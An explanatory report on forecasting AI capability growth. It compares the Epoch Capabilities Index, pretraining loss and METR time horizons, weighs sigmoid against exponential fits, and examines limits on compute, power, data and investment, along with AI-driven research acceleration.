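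Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points more than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. GPT-5 had itself gained 20 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months before it. The record has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 is above even that faster trend.

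The blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (posts since 2024). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The overall record sped up only once, because OpenAI held it after the first change and Anthropic caught up after the second. This would fit METR's separate study of Anthropic, which put the company's recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A new acceleration in Anthropic's scores may be the same change that OpenAI went through a year earlier.

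Epoch AI now calculates the ECI with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each AI model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents this as a better-justified account of the uncertainty. For instance, the Bayesian model estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Switching to this method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

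Perfect scores are still a problem because the formula would require infinite ability for a score of 100%, so the analyst has to replace it with something slightly lower. With α at 1, replacing it with 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the results. It matters more as models improve, since stronger models score 100% more often.

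The ECI also depends on which benchmarks people write. Benchmark writers usually choose tasks that are easy to mark and on which current models' scores will differ. If the new tests of 2024 and 2025 happened to suit reasoning models, part of the faster rise could be due to the tests.

### Pretraining loss: how well a model predicts text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To measure how well it predicts, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The loss can't reach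 zero on real text, because nobody can predict every word that someone will write.

Perplexity is another form of the same measurement, since its logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for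 GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

The improvement sped up in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one.

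Loss is a good measure of pretraining, but companies train their models further afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is how models learn to write working software or to reason through a long proof. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He also warns that a developer could change the measured loss through its choice of training data or test format. That matters if companies agree to limits based on loss, as Pachocki proposes.

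### Why loss changed course and the indices did not

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers had expected one, because a model that predicts text much better should also do better on tests. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

The indices rose while loss was nearly flat because of gains made after pretraining. Kaplan's post, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures that show how far the indices and loss can diverge. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

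| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning raised ability a great deal before 2026. It doesn't explain why the indices failed to speed up once pretraining was improving quickly again, unless gains from later training slowed at about the same time.

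METR's researchers suggest how this could happen in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. A model that does this well can score highly on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss has barely improved, because the benchmarks let it write as much as it needs. If OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output, and its progress in 2026 mostly from better prediction, the indices could rise at a steady rate throughout.

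The note presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived, except on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. If the acceleration came from more output and more attempts, it should be weakest on a test that limits them. Epoch AI offers a related explanation, that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

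The sudden drop in loss may also be several years of progress arriving at once. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, the flat and steep periods should be measured together, because neither is a good guide to the future. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. That is almost three times the earlier rate but well under half the later one. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements.

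Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but concedes that the test set is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. This could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early trend look too flat, which would exaggerate the sevenfold difference. The change couldn't have caused the drop in 2026, two years later.

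Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, helps us choose between these explanations. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different test sets, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values. Because the break appears to some extent on both test sets, it is unlikely to be only an artefact of OpenAI's test set. The break also seems smaller at Anthropic, which had no long flat stretch, as we would expect if gw's account is right. So pretraining probably did speed up in 2026, but by much less than seven times if we leave out the recovery from OpenAI's delay.

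### Whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in ability

To say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we have to assume that equal steps on the scale we measure it on are equal gains in ability. Some critics object that no measure of AI has this property. Similarly, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts minerals in the right order but shows little about the size of the gaps between them. It ranks topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

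For time horizons, the size of a gain depends on whether we count hours or doublings. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added almost seven hours, more than all earlier gains combined. In doublings, it was a gain of 1.2, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The same measurements therefore make recent progress look explosive in hours but steady in doublings. The size of a gap on the ECI similarly depends on the curve used to fit the scores. Another curve could fit about as well as the logistic one, but it would stretch some gaps and shrink others.

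The objection is correct, and it defeats any argument that AI must be about to take off or level off because a graph bends. But it doesn't fully explain why loss and the indices conflict. Rescaling a measure can straighten a bend, but it can't change which of two models is ahead. o3 is ahead of GPT-4.5 on the index but behind it on pretraining loss, so the two measures must be capturing partly different things.

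The objection also doesn't make measurement useless for the question of superhuman AI. To find out whether AI has passed people at some kind of work, we only need to know which of them does it better. To forecast when that will happen, we also have to assume that a regular pattern on the chosen scale will continue. A constant doubling time can be such a pattern even if nobody knows how much ability each doubling adds.

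### From a trend to a date

Suppose the best models now have a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week. This is a reasonable guess, since Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would have grown by December to 32 hours with a doubling every seven months, or to 82 hours with one every 3.6 months. How long would it take to reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work? The horizon has to grow 250-fold, and the number of doublings is

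log₂(10,000/40) = log₂(250) ≈ 8.

At 3.6 months each, eight doublings take 2.4 years, until about spring 2029. At seven months each, they take about 4.6 years, until summer 2031. An error in the starting horizon changes the date less than the choice of doubling time does. If the true starting horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, the date moves by about four months on the faster trend and eight months on the slower one.

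But no agreed time horizon counts as superhuman. The horizon where a model succeeds half the time does not tell us how often a human expert would succeed at a task of that length, and METR's timings include only the people who did. An AI with a horizon of 10,000 hours in software might still be worse than people at negotiation or at running a hospital. Even within software, people can choose very different targets:

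| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, one working year | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 hours, five working years | 8.0 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 hours, fifty working years | 11.3 | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 200 million hours, ten years' work by 10,000 people | 22.3 | 6.7 years | 13.0 years |

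The last target is a rough version of Genewein and colleagues' standard for artificial superintelligence. It stretches METR's measure beyond its definition, which covers only tasks that people can't easily divide among themselves. Still, if the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, moving from a demanding standard to an extremely demanding one delays the date by years rather than centuries.

A shorter doubling time brings the date closer, but the trend behind it may also be newer and so less likely to last. The slower trend dates from 2019, so under Lindy's rule it has a 60% chance of lasting the 4.6 years needed to reach 10,000 hours. If the faster trend began with the reasoning models of late 2024, it has only a 45% chance of lasting the 2.4 years needed, though progress could continue at the slower rate if it ended early.

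## Whether the data can tell continued growth from levelling off

A forecast that the time horizon will grow from 40 hours to 10,000 assumes eight more doublings. A doubter can accept every measurement so far and still argue that the past doublings were the early part of a sigmoid that will flatten before AI reaches 10,000 hours. Unless the flattening has already begun, the measurements alone can't show who is right.

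### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

The usual formula for a sigmoid is

f(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

*K* is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The inflection point comes at time *m*, when the curve is at half of *K*, and *r* is the early growth rate. Long before *m*, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters, which leaves

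f(*t*) ≈ *K* · e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)).

This is ordinary exponential growth. The sigmoid always lies below it by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the sigmoid is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point.

Early data can't fix the ceiling because *K* and *m* affect the early curve only through the product *K* · e^(−*rm*). If we make the ceiling ten times higher and put the inflection point 3.3 doublings later, this product stays the same. Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every six months:

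| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 942 | 6,210 |

For the first three years, the two sigmoids differ by at most 6%. Nobody could detect that difference in real data, where the 95% range for GPT-5's horizon runs from 2 to 8 hours. Even in year 5, when the lower curve reaches its inflection point, the higher curve is less than twice as high, and the estimate for a single model can easily be off by that much. By year 7, it is more than six times as high.

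One reason METR gives for not fitting sigmoids to its data is that small differences in the early points lead to "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. This also weakens the common argument that growth will continue because an exponential fits the past well. That fit isn't evidence against a ceiling, because a sigmoid with a distant ceiling would have produced the same past data.

A slowdown shows up first in the doubling time. On a sigmoid, the doubling time is twice its starting value at the inflection point, but only a quarter longer when the curve has reached a fifth of its ceiling. Changes in measurement can have effects as large as that smaller increase. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. A bigger slowdown would eventually stand out. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, the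 horizon would grow 2.8-fold in the next year instead of eightfold, and after about a year the gap would exceed the error in a typical estimate.

The formula also assumes that growth ends as gradually as it began. A trend that depends on ever larger spending could stop much more suddenly when the money runs out, and the earlier data would give little warning.

### An inflection point in June 2025

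In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data already fitted a levelling off. They fitted a single sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid fit put it far in the future.

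They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · *B* · (1 + γ₂ · *R*)

*B* is base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining. *R* is what a model gains from training to reason at length, and is zero for models without that training. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base and makes that base much more useful.

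Each part follows its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It put the inflection point for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the source of growth just as base ability was levelling off. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

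Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this model, which multiplies several equally steep sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. At first every sigmoid grows exponentially, so the product grows fast. Each time one levels off, the product loses that sigmoid's share of the growth, and after the last inflection point the product can rise at most fourfold. For example, if three technologies each double performance every year, performance doubles every four months. When one levels off, the doubling time becomes six months, then twelve when the second does, and growth stops when the third does. With errors as large as METR's, a graph of this could look exponential until near the end.

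In the theorem, however, the doubling time can only get longer, whereas time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before. Growth in the fitted two-part model can speed up because the reasoning part starts from zero in 2024. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore produce accelerating growth, but only if new ones keep arriving.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by calculating how far each one was from the measured horizons. The errors must be in minutes, since the horizons are no longer than a few hours.

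| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison favors the single sigmoid, which seems to win easily. It was the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise this error. They fitted the two-part curves to models' results on individual tasks, and METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues also judged every curve on the same data used to fit it, which favors curves with more adjustable numbers. The sigmoid has three and METR's exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

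Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A prediction of 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon is off by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors. A prediction of 151 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes on METR's older tasks, is off by only 10% but adds 196. Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after 6 June 2025, so the finding that the inflection point had already passed depends mainly on those three.

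Logarithms are a better choice because they give a 10% error the same weight at every task length, but equal steps on a logarithmic scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

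The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, and o3, whose horizon was two hours. If ability had risen steadily, the horizon should have grown more slowly afterwards. Instead, it doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and o3, and about every four months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown in that period, because if Opus 4.6's horizon is at the bottom of its range, the later doublings took about seven months each. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

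### How later models compared with the curve

The single sigmoid soon proved wrong. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. At its inflection point in June 2025, the fitted curve can't have been much above the 2.3 hours that GPT-5 reached two months later, so it had to level off at about 5 hours or less. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 5 hours already. METR had published that model's result in December 2025, but the model was not among the 15 in the fit.

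METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate uses METR's enlarged task collection, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about 8 hours, which is below the estimate for Opus 4.6 but within its 95% range.

Later results are clearer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that, according to METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working week is about five times the adjusted ceiling.

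The two-part model is harder to test, because its fitted curve hardly differs from METR's exponential until about July 2026. But progress was also faster than that exponential. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours, the horizon would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, well short of a working week. The two-part model predicted that growth would be slowing by then, so its forecast was further off.

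Ge and colleagues could answer that they expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. Pretraining seems to have improved faster in 2026, so perhaps a third sigmoid has begun. This answer may be right, but they could give it whenever growth continued, so the two-part model can't predict a plateau without a separate forecast of breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues recognise this, and leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

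They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the same aim but a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The early part of a sigmoid is hard to tell from an exponential, so METR's data up to 2025 could neither rule out a ceiling nor establish one. This supports the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile, but not the subtitle.

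### Eight curves judged on later data

A better test is to fit a curve to the data up to some date and check it against later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming. It started with as few as four or five data points, predicted all the later ones, then added one point and repeated. The main score was the typical error over the next six months.

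The simplest curve was a straight line, which for the time horizon means a constant doubling time. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepen with time, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a definite date.

On three measures, progress had sped up since 2023, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but the test could easily have missed a change because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

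To test the rankings, Epoch AI left out one data point or a short stretch of data at a time. Several of the steepening curves did about as well as the two lines, so we can't tell the growth rate from this study. This matters a great deal for longer forecasts, because two curves can be equally accurate six months ahead even if one goes to infinity within a few years and the other never does.

The study is good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but it didn't test for a distant ceiling. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, and only the two that use more than one straight line could represent a slowdown. A sigmoid far below its ceiling would have predicted the next six months almost exactly as well as an exponential.

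The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them cover mainly programming and mathematics and the ECI draws heavily on the same subjects. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that the apparent speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons may be a shared artefact.

Lewis similarly points out that scores can't exceed 100%, so progress on a nearly solved benchmark has to slow down even if AI is improving as fast as ever. Under the ECI's formula, if a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, its score on any single benchmark follows a sigmoid. Both those who expect continued growth and those who doubt it should therefore expect scores on an old test to flatten.

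### Plateaus that came late and plateaus that came

Since the data can't locate a distant ceiling, people often rely on a feeling that growth has gone on long enough. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander collects cases where that feeling misled forecasters. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power were about to level out, but solar power kept growing at its old rate. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates in countries where they were falling would soon fall more slowly, but the decline continued. Alexander puts the Wharton sigmoid of Ge and colleagues first on this list.

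These cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early year after year, but not how often they do. Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, and one could also list people who expected growth to continue just before it stopped. Even on his list, a plateau may have eventually arrived. Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, though those of Colombia and Chile are still falling. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs are a better, though imperfect, guide to how often trends continue.

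The airspeed record stopped rising after several kinds of engine had each followed their own sigmoid. Fitting a sigmoid to the propeller years would have given a plateau far too low, while fitting an exponential to the whole record up to the ramjet would have given speeds that nobody has reached.

Alexander thinks a well-informed person could have done better than either of them. An engineer could have calculated the ramjet's top speed, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for a successor. Epidemics are even easier to forecast, because the number of people who can catch the disease limits the number of cases. Someone who knows that limit and how fast the disease spreads can estimate the ceiling while cases are still growing exponentially. In both examples the forecast comes from knowing what limits the growth, and the early curve adds little.

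This applies to AI now. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and has been doubling every 3.6 months. If the ceiling were 80 hours, AI would be at the inflection point today and the doubling time would already be twice what it was. The November measurements count against that. If the ceiling were 400 hours, the horizon would be only 10% below an exponential, far too little to notice, and the inflection point would be less than a year away. If the ceiling were 400,000 hours, the inflection point would be about four years away.

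A ceiling of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, would probably leave AI well short of generally superhuman ability, while a ceiling of 400,000 hours, or 200 working years, might not. The trend so far fits both ceilings almost equally well. To choose between them, we have to know what has driven the growth, how much longer each source can last, and whether anything could replace it.

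## Whether the causes of progress will last

AI companies have improved their models mainly by using more computing power, better data, and better algorithms for building and training them. Computing power requires money, chips and electricity. AI companies' use of all three has grown much faster than the world economy, so this growth can't continue at its present pace for long. The prospects for superhuman AI therefore depend on how soon growth in each slows, and on whether AI can make up the difference by doing some of the research itself.

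### The nearest limit on each input

Most of these growth rates and limits are estimates that Epoch AI published between 2024 and early 2026. The dates are rough and assume that growth continues at the same rate until it reaches the limit.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest known limit | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times a year | electricity and chips | about 2030 |
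| Electricity for those runs | doubles every year | what one site can draw | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI chips, by total computing power | about 3 times a year | packaging and memory | about 2030 |
| Investment | about 60% a year | share of the world economy | early 2030s |
| Training text | doubles every six months | stock of public human writing | 2026 to 2032 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3 times a year | unknown | unknown |

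Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that level in late 2029, so the trend could probably continue until about the end of the decade.

The study projected that a single site would draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one. Companies planned their first one-gigawatt sites for 2026, so with demand doubling every year, a single site would reach 5 gigawatts in 2028 or 2029. A company could then split its training run among several sites, which by the study's estimate might supply 2 to 45 gigawatts in total. The bottlenecks in chip production were packaging and fast memory. The estimate of how many chips would be available for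 one training run in 2030 ranged from 20 million to 400 million, so the date in the table could easily be wrong by a couple of years.

Investment in AI depends on what AI earns. Leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, some 60% more than in 2025. Six more years of 60% growth would take their investment above $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of world output. Investors might fund that if AI were doing a large share of the world's work, but they would probably stop much earlier if revenue disappointed them.

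### Diminishing returns to computing power

Pretraining loss falls with computing power in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The rest is the reducible loss, and *b* sets how fast it falls as computing power grows. If *b* is 0.05, using ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by only 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the reducible loss requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power, which would take ten years if computing power grew fourfold each year.

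Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, estimated the figure of 0.05 in 2020 using a version of the formula without E. Researchers at DeepMind included E in 2022, and their results imply a *b* of about 0.15. At that value, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes only about 90 times the computing power, or a little over three years of growth. The two estimates differ partly because a slow fall towards zero can look much like a faster fall towards a floor.

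With either value, each equal percentage cut in the reducible loss requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. These diminishing returns were present when AI improved fastest, so they aren't in themselves a reason to expect a plateau. Exponential growth in computing power has offset them so far. If that growth slowed from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, halving the reducible loss with a *b* of 0.05 would take 34 years instead of ten.

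Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. If efficiency triples each year while computing power quadruples, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and loss halves in 5.6 years. The formula doesn't show how much ability a given cut in loss will bring.

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain from training would take about 10,000 times as much computing power.

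Companies could make such increases at first because reinforcement learning used only a small part of their computing power. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from training done after pretraining. If reinforcement learning's share of a company's training budget rises from 1% to 50% in two years while the whole budget quadruples each year, computing power for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year. But once the share stops rising, that computing power can grow only as fast as the budget, at fourfold a year.

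*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The slowdown may still come, or better pretraining may have arrived in time to make up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

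### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the pretraining gains that came from data from those that came from methods of building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. An improvement in either is worth a factor of 12 if it lets a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the computing power.

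Better data contributed a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model design contributed a factor of 3.7. The two were nearly independent, so their combined effect was a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole web, and some of their makers trained a separate program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

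The experiment used at most about a two-millionth of the computing power estimated for GPT-4, and the result may not hold for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han add that better designs may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible, since the old designs tended to fail as models grew. Their comparison leaves out that benefit because it was made at a fixed small size.

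If data does matter this much, running out of it would be a serious problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens going into today's models, so the largest companies may already be near the limit. These companies also train on synthetic data, which is text written by AI. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data works, and they say that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if the gains from it are limited. They have no particular reason to expect a stall, and the recent fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that one hadn't happened by late 2026.

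### What long tasks cost

A time horizon of 40 hours is of limited use if the AI costs more than the person it replaces. Suppose a person charges $150 an hour and an AI does a one-hour task for $1.50. If the AI's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, it stays at 1% of the human cost. It may grow faster, though, because on a long task a model has to keep rereading its earlier work and recovering from mistakes. If doubling the length of a task quadruples the AI's cost, the AI becomes more expensive than the person at 100 hours. If doubling the length multiplies the cost by 2.8, that happens at 10,000 hours. Halving the price of computing would raise the first threshold to 200 hours and the second to 40,000.

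A public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible allows one real comparison of what people and AI achieve for the same money. Two frequent contributors estimate that the human labour behind each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, worked on the same goal in six long runs, using models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They were better value than people up to a budget of at most about $3,000, after which people did better. Experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and a better setup would have needed fewer of them. The result supports the idea that AI loses its cost advantage on larger jobs, but it covers one kind of work and models that are no longer the best.

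Total spending on agents is rising fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) discusses an OpenAI graph on which the researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August. If the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, it comes to $750 a day, which is still affordable for someone so highly paid. Twelve more monthly doublings would make it $3 million a day, so this growth can't last another year unless prices collapse. But researchers may just be giving agents more work, so we can't tell from the spending figures whether each task is getting more expensive compared with a person.

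### When better AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, but OpenAI thinks the agents are already worth the money. If better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI, progress could speed up without any growth in other inputs.

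Whether it would keep speeding up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the ability of AI and *Q* all the research effort spent on it so far, and suppose that

*A* = *Q*^*r*.

If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles ability. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times the effort. Now suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort added each year is proportional to ability. In suitable units, d*Q*/d*t* = *A* = *Q*^*r*, and the growth rate of ability is

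(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *r* · *Q*^(*r* − 1).

When *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as effort accumulates. Ability keeps rising, but more and more slowly compared with an exponential. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and in the formula ability becomes infinite at a definite date. In reality some other limit would intervene first. If the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, the later ones take:

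| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With an *r* of 2, all the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the 29 months after the first.

AI can also speed up progress a lot when *r* is below 1, as long as people keep adding other inputs. Suppose hiring and new computers raise research effort at a steady rate *g*. Ability then grows at a rate of *r* · *g* without AI's help and eventually at *r* · *g* / (1 − *r*) with it. When *r* is 0.5, AI's help eventually doubles the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating after that. So if AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, that alone doesn't prove that *r* is above 1.

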